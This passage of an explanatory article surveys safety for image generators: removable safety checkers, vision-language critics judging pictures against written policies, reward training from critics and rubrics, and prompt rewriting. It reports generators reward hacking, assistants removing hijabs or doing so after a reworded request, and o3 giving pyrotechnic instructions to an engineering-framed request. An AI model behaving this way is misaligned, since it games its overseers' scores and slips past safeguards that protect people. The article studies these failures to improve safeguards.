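The difference matters most when a developer releases the weights. Stable Diffusion's safety checker was a separate program that ran after the generator, so anyone with the model on their own computer could remove it by changing a few lines of code. They could remove any check on requests in the same way. Of the three kinds of filter, only data filtering still has an effect after someone downloads the model, and fine-tuning could undo that too.

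If a company runs the generator on its own servers, a separate filter can catch what safety guidance or concept erasure missed, and the company can replace it without changing the generator. A filter that follows written instructions is even easier to change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which lets OpenAI update its safety policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. This kind of filter needs more computing and takes longer to answer, and it works only if the model applies the written policy correctly.

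## How well can a vision-language model judge a picture against written rules?

A vision-language model can judge pictures accurately if the rules describe visible facts and a program breaks the job into small questions. This approach reached 95% accuracy in a test by researchers at Meta and elsewhere. Critics do much worse when the policy changes, because the judgments of many of them depend largely on what is in the picture and very little on the rules. A rule about visible facts can also leave out its own purpose.

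### Why "is this image safe?" is a poor question

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted a critic that could apply a constitution without training on human-labelled examples. (An MLLM is a multimodal large language model, here a vision-language model.) They first asked four open models whether each picture showed anything "not appropriate for public viewing". The largest, InternVL2-76B, caught 63% of the violating images, and 80% when given all 14 rules of their constitution in a single prompt. But the longer prompt lowered the recall of a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 55% to 37%.

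Wang and colleagues attribute the models' mistakes to three problems. First, words like "appropriate" have no fixed meaning, so many borderline cases would divide even experts. Second, long rules are hard for the models to apply. One model judged that a picture broke a rule against injuries that indicate imminent death, although nobody in it was close to dying. Third, models infer too much from the surroundings. Given a picture with blood on the ground and on an animal's legs, another model wrongly judged that the animal's throat was slit.

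Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve these problems. With the full constitution in the prompt, it lowered InternVL2-76B's accuracy from 85.5% to 82.2%.

### Turning a vague rule into a checkable one

Wang and colleagues start by having a language model rate how objective each rule is, from 1 to 10, and rewrite any rule that scores below 9. One original rule, that people in swimwear or underwear should not have their legs spread "in a suggestive way", scored 6. Replacing that phrase with "by an angle exceeding 90 degrees" raised the score to 9. Users can change the angle. InternVL2-76B's accuracy was 74% with the old wording and 98% with the new.

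This gain shows that the critic applies the new rule more reliably, but not that the new rule serves the same purpose as the old one. A swimmer stretching beside a pool might break it, while a plainly sexual pose at 80 degrees would not. Another rewritten rule would exclude a picture of a gardener pulling weeds, because it bans pictures of anyone bending at the waist with their buttocks level with or above their torso, even fully clothed.

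The objectivity scores are also rough. The rule against showing someone taking a shower or bath scored 10 in the original list and 9 in the revised one, even though its wording was the same.

### From a rule to a verdict

The full method, called CLUE, checks a picture against one rule at a time:

1. CLIP compares the picture with each rule, and the program skips any rule with a cosine similarity below 0.22. This removes 67% of the rules and saves a lot of time. It also removes 3.4% of the rules that the pictures really do break, and no later step checks those rules again.
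2. A language model splits each rule into simple conditions, which it needs to do only once. The rule about fatal injuries becomes "a person or animal is visible", "the body has visible, bloody injuries" and "the injuries seem to cause imminent death". A picture breaks the rule only if it meets all three.
3. The critic answers "Yes" or "No" for each condition, and the program corrects the answer for bias.
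4. If the answer is still uncertain, the critic reasons about the condition at length and then summarises its verdict.

The correction in step 3 uses the probabilities that the critic gives to the two possible answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A cut-off of 0.5 seems natural, but it works badly because the critic has expectations before it sees the picture. For example, InternVL2-76B gave the condition about imminent death a score below 0.5 for many pictures that clearly met it, probably because such injuries were rare in its training data. CLUE therefore asks the same question again without the picture. With the default settings, its rules simplify to

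condition not met if score with picture < 0.7 × score without picture

condition met if score with picture > 0.8 + 0.2 × score without picture

Suppose the score without the picture is 0.10. CLUE then rejects the condition if the score with the picture is below 0.07 and accepts it if the score is above 0.82. A picture that scores 0.35 would count as a "No" under the simple cut-off, but CLUE examines it further because the picture has made "Yes" much more likely. This correction mostly prevents hasty rejections, and it never accepts a condition with a score below 0.8.

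Another check tests whether the surroundings misled the critic. An object detector finds the part of the picture that the condition is about, and the program removes it and has the critic score the picture again. If the score falls by more than 0.6, the condition counts as met, because the score depended on that part. If the score barely changes, the critic may have been reacting to something else, such as blood on the ground, and the case goes on to step 4.

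Removing the bias correction hurt the small model InternVL2-8B most, lowering its accuracy from 87.4% to 66.6%. Accuracy fell to 82.7% when the rules were not split into conditions. The slow reasoning step ran only about 1.2 times per picture.

### How accurate is it?

To test CLUE, Wang and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate about 700 pictures that break one of the 14 rules and 700 that come close without breaking any. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

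| Critic model | Vague question: recall | Accuracy | All rules at once: recall | Accuracy | CLUE: recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.2% | 74.4% | 36.7% | 68.0% | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 15.5% | 57.6% | 32.3% | 65.9% | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 80.0% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 66.6% | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| InternVL2-76B | 62.6% | 71.8% | 79.7% | 85.5% | 95.9% | 94.8% |

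With CLUE, even the two small models beat the largest one given the full list of rules. The gain depends on the rule, though. On the rule about decaying bodies, InternVL2-76B's accuracy fell from 95% with the full list to 87.5% with CLUE. CLUE helps most with rules that don't follow from ordinary ideas of decency, such as the one about the angle of someone's legs.

The test is also easier for CLUE than real use would be. All the pictures are synthetic, and some of the "borderline" ones are clear-cut, such as a full bathtub with nobody in it. Nine of the rules concern nudity or sexual poses and the other five concern gore, so the test doesn't measure how well CLUE judges hate, deception or harassment.

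### Classifiers that take a policy as input

Another option is to train a critic for the job. LlavaGuard, from 2024, and Google's ShieldGemma 2 are vision-language models fine-tuned to classify unsafe images. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), LlavaGuard has nine fixed categories of harm. Users can exempt a category or adjust its rules but can't add a new one. ShieldGemma has six categories, and users can edit the prompt or change the score at which it flags a picture.

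LlavaGuard caught only 26% of violations in Wang and colleagues' pictures. The test was hard because its rules differed from those LlavaGuard was trained on, but a classifier that takes a policy as input should handle new rules.

Piao and colleagues tested this ability more directly with 62 pairs of pictures. Each pair consists of an unsafe picture and a nearly identical copy in which an image editor has removed the problem, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled every picture under five policies. The most permissive allows all of them, and the strictest bans even a kiss. The scores below use F1, which combines precision and recall:

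F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

LlavaGuard averaged 44.2 across the five policies and ShieldGemma 2 averaged 27.5, measured by F1 for all but the most permissive policy, which used accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no special safety training, averaged 48.7. Safety training had apparently taught the classifiers one policy and made them worse at following others. In an extreme case, a model that Piao and colleagues fine-tuned on only the most permissive policy classified every picture as safe under all five.

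Their own classifier, SafeGuard-VL, was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts under the supplied policy. It correctly allowed a picture of an antique revolver in a museum under a policy that permitted educational displays, while an earlier classifier flagged the gun. But its average score was 45.6, below the general model's, and it reached 49.4 only after training on edited pictures made in the same way as the test pictures.

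*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test in which the same picture is often acceptable under one policy but violates another. The test uses 265 pictures and 28 policies covering areas such as nudity, privacy and text in images. Its Policy Shift Score looks at pairs of opposite verdicts on the same picture and measures the share for which a critic gets both right. QwenGuard in the table comes from the LlavaGuard project.

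| Critic | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| QwenGuard | 47.2 | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | – |

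A critic that guessed each verdict at random would get both right a quarter of the time and score 25. The first four classifiers score far lower because they usually give the same verdict under both policies, so one of the two must be wrong.

PolicyShiftGuard, Song and colleagues' own model, learns from matched pairs. For a picture that one policy blocks and another allows, training minimises

max(0, m − (unsafe score under the blocking policy − unsafe score under the allowing policy))

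The penalty disappears once the two scores differ by at least the margin m, so the model can't succeed by reacting to the picture alone. Without the penalty, its F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

Its lead is smaller than it appears in the table, because half the test uses policies from the same family as its training data. On the other half, its accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 78.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, although it still scored higher on policy shifts. It is also faster, taking 0.16 seconds per verdict compared with about six.

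Training PolicyShiftGuard to write out its reasoning before the verdict lowered its F1 by 12 points. Constitutional AI similarly found that large models could improve an answer without criticising it first. But a verdict of about five tokens includes only the category that a picture violates, not what to change.

### Do critics agree with people?

*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested whether earlier critics preferred the clearly better picture in a pair. To make some of the safety pairs, the researchers took I2P prompts, removed the one or two most toxic words from each, and generated a picture from each version. For others, they painted over the indecent part of a picture.

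Critics based on CLIP did better than open vision-language models at judging image quality and whether a picture matched its prompt, but worse at judging safety. Excluding ties, the original CLIP chose the safer picture in only a third of the safety pairs, which is worse than chance. This is probably because CLIP scores pictures by how closely they match the prompt, and an unsafe picture can match very well. GPT-4o was the best critic overall in 2024. Vision-language models also gave more accurate and stable ratings in words than in numbers, which is a reason to use verbal ratings in a rubric.

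Simple agreement rates can make a critic look better than it is. Suppose a critic and a person each flag 5% of pictures but never flag the same one. They still agree on 90% of pictures. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so κ is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Perfect agreement would give 1.

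*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) used kappa to measure how closely models agreed with people about the quality of generated pictures. GPT-4o scored 0.18 for overall quality, and its best result was 0.23, for whether the requested objects were present. Agreement between two groups of people, AI researchers and college students, ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with people's, so kappa alone makes it look worse than it was. These figures concern quality rather than safety, and newer models may do better.

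For safety, the closest thing to a current measure is Song and colleagues' comparison, in which people were 11 percentage points more accurate than the best critic. It doesn't measure agreement directly, because accuracy depended on a generated answer key. Three vision-language models described each picture by majority vote, and a program applied the policies to those descriptions to produce the answers counted as correct. Some of the people's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the descriptions.

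### The hijab and the dress

Benchmarks like these take the rules as given, but a critic can apply a rule perfectly and still allow something harmful. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026), published on 1 October 2026, describes a small test that illustrates this. The Guardian asked AI assistants to remove a hijab from a picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so, and ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini refused, citing consent, but produced a picture of the woman without the hijab when asked to make her look more "western". Claude, which can't edit images, said it would have refused anyway.

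ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT said this would expose her body, whereas a hijab is a head covering. Grok called removing the hijab a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". ChatGPT later accepted that exposing the hair of a woman who wears a hijab "can be a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice".

The test used only a few requests and images of AI-generated women, so it can't show how often assistants make such edits or how they treat photographs of real people. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour may also be wrong. Still, the pattern fits a rule about visible skin. Such a rule is easy to check, and it protects many people from sexual humiliation. But the underlying wrong is changing someone's appearance in a way they would object to, which for many women includes uncovering their hair.

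SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) traces the gap to companies' rules, which borrow heavily from laws and platform policies on intimate images. In January 2026, after users had Grok undress women in photographs posted on X, the company blocked edits that put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction did not address edits that removed or added women's religious or cultural clothing, which WIRED had found in about 5% of the 500 Grok pictures it reviewed that month.

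A company could easily add a rule against removing religious head coverings. That rule would be about as easy to check as the one about dresses, and it would have covered all the head coverings in the Guardian's test. But it wouldn't stop anyone from adding a hijab to a picture of a woman who doesn't wear one. More rules could cover more cases, but checking a picture against them couldn't establish whether the person agreed.

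The broader principle, "respect people's dignity", covers far more than "don't expose skin", but two critics, or the same critic on two occasions, may apply it differently. Google's policy for Gemini already bans content that violates people's privacy or insults them, which could plausibly cover the hijab edit, yet Gemini made it after a change of wording.

A reasonable compromise is to use checkable rules for clear cases and have the critic consider the broader principle when no rule applies. The rules can also include more context. For example, Song and colleagues' policies can allow nudity in medical pictures and block it elsewhere. This only works for context that the rule writers included and the critic can recognise.

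### What critics tend to miss

Models often miss small details. One of Wang and colleagues' rules bans kissing with teeth visible. When given all the rules in one prompt, InternVL2-76B caught only 9% of the pictures that broke this one. CLUE caught 93%, partly because it crops the picture when the relevant object fills less than 1% of it.

Text in images is also hard to judge, because a fraudulent advertisement may look honest until someone reads the small print. Song and colleagues found that critics generally did worse on rules about text, privacy, brands and regulated goods than on rules about nudity and violence, which are often recognisable at a glance.

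Irony can reverse the meaning of what a critic recognises in a picture. A cartoon that mocks a racist slogan has to show the slogan, and a critic that checks for the words will flag the cartoon. Meaning also varies by culture, so a gesture or garment can be ordinary in one country and offensive in another. A written policy can explain some of these differences, but only if its writers know about them.

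Whether a picture breaks a rule can also depend on who is in it. A critic may recognise a famous politician, but it cannot reliably tell whether an unfamiliar face belongs to a real private person, or whether a young-looking person is an adult.

Other facts, such as consent and whether the event shown really happened, aren't in the picture at all. In the Guardian's test, a critic given only the finished picture of a woman with uncovered hair would have found nothing wrong. It would have needed the original picture and the request to detect the change.

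Finally, people can fool critics deliberately with pictures or prompts designed to produce the wrong verdict.

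## Can a critic's verdicts train the image generator?

Training image generators on a critic's verdicts works, and the methods closely resemble the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI. In 2026, two research groups turned written criteria into a reward and trained generators whose pictures people preferred, but the criteria were about quality rather than safety. Safety training has relied on cruder signals, such as nudity detectors or the assumption that removing unsafe content from a prompt makes the picture safe. Even so, one such method cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's unsafe-output rate from 51% to 7%.

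### Learning from pairs of pictures

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate preference model, as Constitutional AI does. It trains the generator on prompts paired with a preferred output and a rejected one, making the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the original model.

The probability that a diffusion model will draw a particular picture is hard to compute, so the diffusion version of DPO uses the error in the model's noise prediction instead. A low error on a picture roughly means that the model is likely to draw pictures like it. Training minimises

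loss = −log σ(−β × [(E⁺ − E⁺_ref) − (E⁻ − E⁻_ref)])

E⁺ is the model's error on a noisy version of the preferred picture, E⁻ is the same for the rejected picture, and "ref" marks the errors of the frozen copy of the model. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given gap counts.

Suppose the frozen copy's error is 0.50 on both pictures. Before training, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training moves the errors to 0.45 on the safe picture and 0.55 on the unsafe one, the bracket becomes −0.10. With β = 10, the loss falls to about 0.31. Errors of 0.55 and 0.65 would give the same loss, even though the model has got worse at both pictures, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the model can still make safe pictures as well as before.

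*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), originally called SafetyDPO, applied DPO to safety. It started with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories. A language model wrote unsafe prompts around each concept, then rewrote each prompt to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. The generator drew one picture from each version. Training then favoured the safe picture for both prompts. Including the safe prompt helps the model keep its ability to follow harmless requests.

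The researchers trained a separate adapter for each category because the same object can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. Knives, for example, are fine in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. They then merged the seven adapters by keeping, for each unit, the version that most often had the strongest response across a sample of unsafe prompts. The merged adapter had unsafe-output rates of 4% to 9%, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single adapter trained on all seven categories.

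The table shows unsafe-output rates on the researchers' own test prompts, on I2P, and on Unsafe Diffusion, another set of prompts written by people. Q16 and NudeNet flagged the unsafe outputs, as in the original tests of Safe Latent Diffusion.

| Generator | Method | Own prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 51% | 36% | 52% |
| | Safe Latent Diffusion | 27% | 19% | 30% |
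| | Erased Stable Diffusion | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| | Unified Concept Editing | 33% | 30% | 38% |
| | AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | 49% | 31% | 47% |
| | AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 11% |

The older methods were given only the seven category names, because they failed when given all 723 concepts. The comparison therefore mostly shows that preference training can handle a long list of concepts. AlignGuard also resisted four kinds of adversarial prompt, with rates of 7% to 12%, compared with 43% to 67% for the original model. It lowered CLIPScore on ordinary captions from 33.5 to 32.3. Yousaf and colleagues found that a drop this small can hide a real loss of detail.

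Liu and colleagues also tried teaching the generator to refuse. The unsafe-output rate was 21% when the preferred picture was plain black and 16% when it was the unsafe picture with a warning sign on top. The rate was only 7% when the preferred picture was a safe one of a similar scene. This is encouraging for critique-and-revise, because the safe picture has the same role as the rewritten answer in Constitutional AI.

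However, no critic checks the pictures, so the method assumes that the unsafe prompt gave an unsafe picture and the edited prompt gave a safe one. The classifiers flagged only about half of the original model's pictures for the unsafe test prompts, so many training pairs probably contrast two harmless pictures. A critic could remove those pairs and catch unsafe pictures that came from the edited prompts.

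*Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) lists DUO, a method that, like AlignGuard, treats safety as preference optimisation. *VCE* (2025) warns that applying DPO directly to safety can make fine-tuning unstable in autoregressive generators.

### Training on edited captions

Preference training does not always need pairs of pictures. In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) start with a picture and its correct caption, then have a language model write a wrong caption. The language model follows four written principles for changing the objects, their attributes, their arrangement or the setting. For example, "three trees" might become "five trees". The loss has the same form as before, but it compares the image generator's errors on one picture under the two captions. Training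 lowers the error with the correct caption relative to the error with the wrong one.

The method needs no image critic or human preference labels, and the researchers report that it beats standard DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. But it trains the model to follow prompts, not to be safe. The four principles describe ways to make a caption wrong, so they are instructions for producing data rather than a constitution. Adapting the method to safety would also be awkward, because a harmful picture has no "correct" caption that the model should learn to obey.

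### Scoring the finished picture

Reinforcement learning lets a critic judge the generator's current outputs instead of a fixed set of pairs. The partly denoised image is the state, each denoising step is an action, and the critic's score for the finished image is the reward.

The most influential recent method is Flow-GRPO, from 2025. As Liu, He and Li explain in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a flow-matching generator normally follows a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture, so it has no alternative actions to learn from. Flow-GRPO adds a little new noise at each step, so the same starting noise can lead to different pictures. Training can then make the steps that led to good pictures more likely.

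For each prompt, the generator draws a group of pictures, and the critic's scores become advantages:

advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a critic gives four pictures scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, where 1 means that the picture follows the rule. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two pictures more likely and the other two less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can change the model, and there is usually also a penalty for drifting from the original model, called the KL penalty.

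If all four pictures break the rule, every score equals the mean and the generator learns nothing from the group. This happens often with difficult prompts. Flow-GRPO's released models were trained with groups of 24. If the generator draws an acceptable picture only 5% of the time, about 29% of such groups (0.95²⁴) contain no acceptable picture.

Rare violations cause the opposite problem. If 1% of the pictures for a prompt break the rule, about 79% of groups of 24 contain no violation and give no signal. When one picture in a group breaks the rule, its advantage is about −4.8, while each of the others gets about +0.2. A false alarm would push the model just as hard, so a critic's precision matters in training as well as in filtering.

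Nearly equal scores can also mislead. Scores of 0.71, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.70 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0, although the difference may be noise. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by ignoring any group whose scores have a standard deviation below 0.05. The paper uses this filter to train a critic, but it would make sense for a generator too.

Another weakness is that every denoising step gets the same advantage, even though early steps set the composition and late ones add detail. DenseGRPO, a successor to Flow-GRPO, estimates the finished image after each step and credits the step with the change in score. TreeGRPO branches several images from the same half-finished one, so any difference in their scores must come from the later steps. The branching made training 2.4 times as fast.

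### New abilities or better odds?

Training with Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, asked how much of this gain the original model could match with more attempts. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the original model needed 4 to 10 pictures per prompt to do as well as the trained model did with one. It solved almost every prompt in these categories at least once in 32 attempts, so training mostly made its good pictures more frequent.

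The results were different for spatial relations, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella. The original model got these right in 16% of pictures and failed all 32 attempts on 31 of 100 prompts. The trained model got them right in 94% of pictures overall and 93% for those 31 prompts. Zhang and Liu suggest that the prompts failed for a shared reason, so successes on some of them also fixed the others.

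If a generator already produces an acceptable picture some of the time, a company could generate eight per prompt and let the critic choose one. In Zhang and Liu's test, this recovered about 90% of the gain from training on every skill except spatial relations, where it recovered 41%. But it requires generating eight times as many pictures, and it doesn't help with an open model whose users skip the critic. Training could help with prompts that always produce violating pictures, but only if many prompts share the cause.

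### Turning written criteria into rewards

The usual reward for image quality comes from a model trained on people's choices between pictures. It outputs a single number, with no indication of what the number depends on. A rubric splits the judgment into written criteria, which makes the reward more like a constitution. The rubric methods here all train for quality or prompt-following, not safety.

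Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn one set of rules that applies to every prompt. They start with 256 pairs of pictures for which people's preferences are known. A vision-language model explains each preference and turns the explanation into general rules. A critic then scores pictures by each rule, and the total score is

score = Σ weight of rule × P("yes", the picture meets the rule)

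A regression chooses the weights that best predict people's preferences and drops rules that add little. The system then writes new rules to cover the pairs it still ranks wrongly and repeats the process. With an 8-billion-parameter critic, the rules picked the preferred picture 62.5% of the time on the MMRB2 benchmark, where random guessing would get 50%. The same critic got 59.4% when asked to compare the pictures directly.

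That modest accuracy was enough to train on. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the rules with Flow-GRPO raised its score on TIIF, a test of following short prompts, from 65.3% to 71.6%. Training on HPSv3, a conventional preference model, raised it to 68.8%. Thirty annotators also chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts, and they picked the one from the model trained on the rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The published margin of error, about four points either way, is probably too narrow, because it seems to treat all the choices as independent even though they covered only 20 prompts.

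RubricRM instead writes a new rubric for each prompt. Its critic lists the criteria, gives them weights that add up to 1, describes what each score means, and scores two pictures from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The larger version reached 72.0% on the MMRB2 benchmark, compared with 69.2% for the best earlier reward model and 74.4% for Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures measure the critic, so they don't show how well a generator would learn from it.

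*Lens* (2026) describes how Microsoft used a similar idea to train a generator. GPT-4.1 wrote ten criteria for each of 8,406 prompts, and the team added a general one about whether the picture is coherent and physically plausible. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts at every training step, or more than 200,000 pictures over 180 steps. Variety in the prompts helped, as the model scored 0.930 on GenEval after training on the full set and 0.916 after training on a quarter of it. However, these results test the choice of prompts and don't isolate the effect of the criteria.

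The strongest evidence comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, by Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026). They trained a preference model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare pictures without knowing which model made them. They combined it with two checklists for each prompt. The first covers whether the picture includes everything the user requested, and the second covers whether it adds anything unwanted. They used the second only for strict requests, because someone who asks for an Impressionist country road may also welcome some flowers.

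The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained version of FLUX.2-dev to the original. A "veto" removes the preference reward when a picture has a known fault.

| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus the checklist of unwanted content | 64.2% | 56.1% |
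| The same, plus vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Neither a preference model nor a checklist was enough alone, and training on the checklist made the pictures clearly worse. The Gemini figures are somewhat too high because the researchers also used Gemini, on the same prompts, to pick the best of five checkpoints from each run. User votes on Arena's leaderboard are better evidence. The final model scored 69 points higher there than the original, which by the usual Elo formula means it would win about 60% of direct comparisons.

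### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Reward hacking happens when a model learns to raise its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. Bai and colleagues saw a mild form when their chatbot started adding stock reassurance. The problem is serious in image generation. When Ban and colleagues trained on a preference model alone, the reward kept climbing while actual quality levelled off and then fell.

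The faults are often easy to see. When Kao and colleagues asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, a generator trained on HPSv3 added a person they hadn't requested, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. Ban and colleagues examined 205 of their model's failures and found that it repeatedly garbled text and drifted towards photographs even when the prompt specified a storybook illustration.

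Rubrics make some of these faults easier to find, but a generator can exploit them too. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on preferences and the checklist of requested content also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Extra objects like this can make the requested content easier for a critic to recognise.

Ban and colleagues' veto works as follows:

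adjusted preference reward = preference reward − v × max(preference reward, 0)

Here v is 1 if a detector finds one of the known faults and 0 otherwise. The veto prevents a faulty picture from getting a positive preference reward, but it adds nothing to the reward of a picture without the fault. When the researchers instead gave a bonus for avoiding the faults, the win rate with the Gemini judge was only 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. A bonus gives the model one more score to exploit. But the veto covers only faults someone has already noticed, and it didn't clearly improve the model until the researchers averaged the weights of the models trained with and without it.

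Training also makes pictures more alike. Zhang and Liu compared eight pictures for the same prompt and found that Flow-GRPO reduced their variety by about a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. Part of this loss is harmless, because wrong pictures are wrong in many different ways, and correcting them reduces variety. But a version trained without the KL penalty gave every picture the same pale background and nearly the same composition. It also drew "a white sandwich" correctly 3% of the time, compared with 28% for the original model and 84% for the version with the penalty.

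The penalty has a drawback that could matter for safety. When prompted for "a purple bear", the original model draws a toy, which the detector behind the reward doesn't classify as a bear. The model kept drawing toys when trained with the penalty but drew the animal when trained without it. Zhang and Liu attribute this to the penalty preserving how the model interprets particular words. If so, the penalty might also preserve harmful associations, like the one Schramowski and colleagues found between "japanese body" and nudity, unless training included many prompts that exposed the problem.

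### Rewards for safety

The most fully reported work on reinforcement learning for safety has so far used simpler rewards than these rubrics. FlowErase-RL, for example, relies on a nudity detector. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) uses group-relative training with a reward based on a "safe" direction in CLIP's embedding space, which avoids training a separate safety critic. It reports better results than supervised fine-tuning and training on fixed pairs. But CLIP is a questionable basis for such a reward because it did badly at choosing the safer picture in MJ-BENCH.

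In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, the small network that steers the frozen generator earns, during drawing,

reward = drop in unsafe score − cost of intervening − distance from the unsteered picture

with the drop counting for more in later steps. The unsafe score comes from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool, which a small probe learns to imitate so that training runs faster. The finished picture earns a further reward for looking good, being safe and matching the prompt. For an unsafe prompt, the last two conflict, because a picture that matches the request closely is likely to be the one the safety score marks down. FlowErase-RL avoids this by comparing the picture with a cleaned-up prompt.

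None of these three rewards takes a written policy, so changing the rules would require a new detector or a new direction. Replacing the detector with a vision-language model that applies written rules looks technically straightforward, since Lens already trained on a language model's scores for written criteria. Getting accurate verdicts is harder, because many critics give the same verdict whatever policy they receive, and a generator trained on their scores would learn the same fault. The generator could also learn to draw bland pictures for any request close to breaking the rules, so the training prompts would need to include many acceptable ones about wounds, war and protest, with a reward for drawing them well.

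How the safety score is combined with the others also matters. Lamba and colleagues distinguish methods that treat safety as an explicit constraint from those that treat it as one more preference. If the scores are just added together, high scores for beauty and matching the prompt can offset the penalty for breaking a rule. A veto prevents this, but Ban and colleagues' veto would need to be stricter for safety because it cancels only the preference reward. A picture that breaks a rule could still earn points for containing everything a harmful prompt asked for.

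## Does it help to revise the request before drawing?

Revising the request helps because it doesn't require a diffusion model to judge its own pictures, which it can't do. Instead, a language model checks the prompt against a policy and rewrites it if necessary before the generator draws. In a test reported in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a mode that turns harmful requests into safe ones produced violating images less than a third as often as the ordinary mode. But the filters missed a larger share of the violating images it did produce, so such images would have reached the user at almost the same rate in both modes.

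### A worked rewrite

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, give the example prompt "naked running is forbidden". The sentence is harmless, but a generator may draw a naked runner because it has no good way to draw "forbidden". Their system, VALOR, looks for prompts like this, where a word of prohibition applies to something unsafe, and sends them to a language model for rewriting. Its written instructions include removing nudity and using abstract symbols for prohibitions. A rewriter that follows them might produce:

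"A park sign with a runner icon inside a red circle, crossed by a diagonal line."

This rewrite is safe, but the sign now bans running altogether. A better rewrite would be "a park sign that reads 'Runners must wear clothes', beside a jogger in shorts and a T-shirt". A language model can compare both rewrites with the original and choose the better one before the generator draws anything.

VALOR also checks for ideas that are harmless alone but offensive together, such as pole dancing in a congress. Concept erasure handles these combinations badly. VALOR has lists of sensitive places and unsuitable acts, and it flags a prompt that is close in meaning to an entry from each.

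### From DALL·E 3 to safe completions

As early as October 2023, ChatGPT rewrote users' requests to get better pictures and to apply OpenAI's guidelines, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). For instance, it removed the names of public figures and made branded objects generic. It also specified more varied people when a prompt like "a portrait of a veterinarian" did not describe the person. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts a second time raised an internal score for following the guidelines from 64.0 to 75.3, but OpenAI launched without this step, partly because of the delay it added.

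ChatGPT did this by following instructions. OpenAI later trained its language models, starting with GPT-5, to look for a safe way to help (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). Earlier models learned to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. One of them, o3, gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

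Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model can answer fully, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative. Its reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

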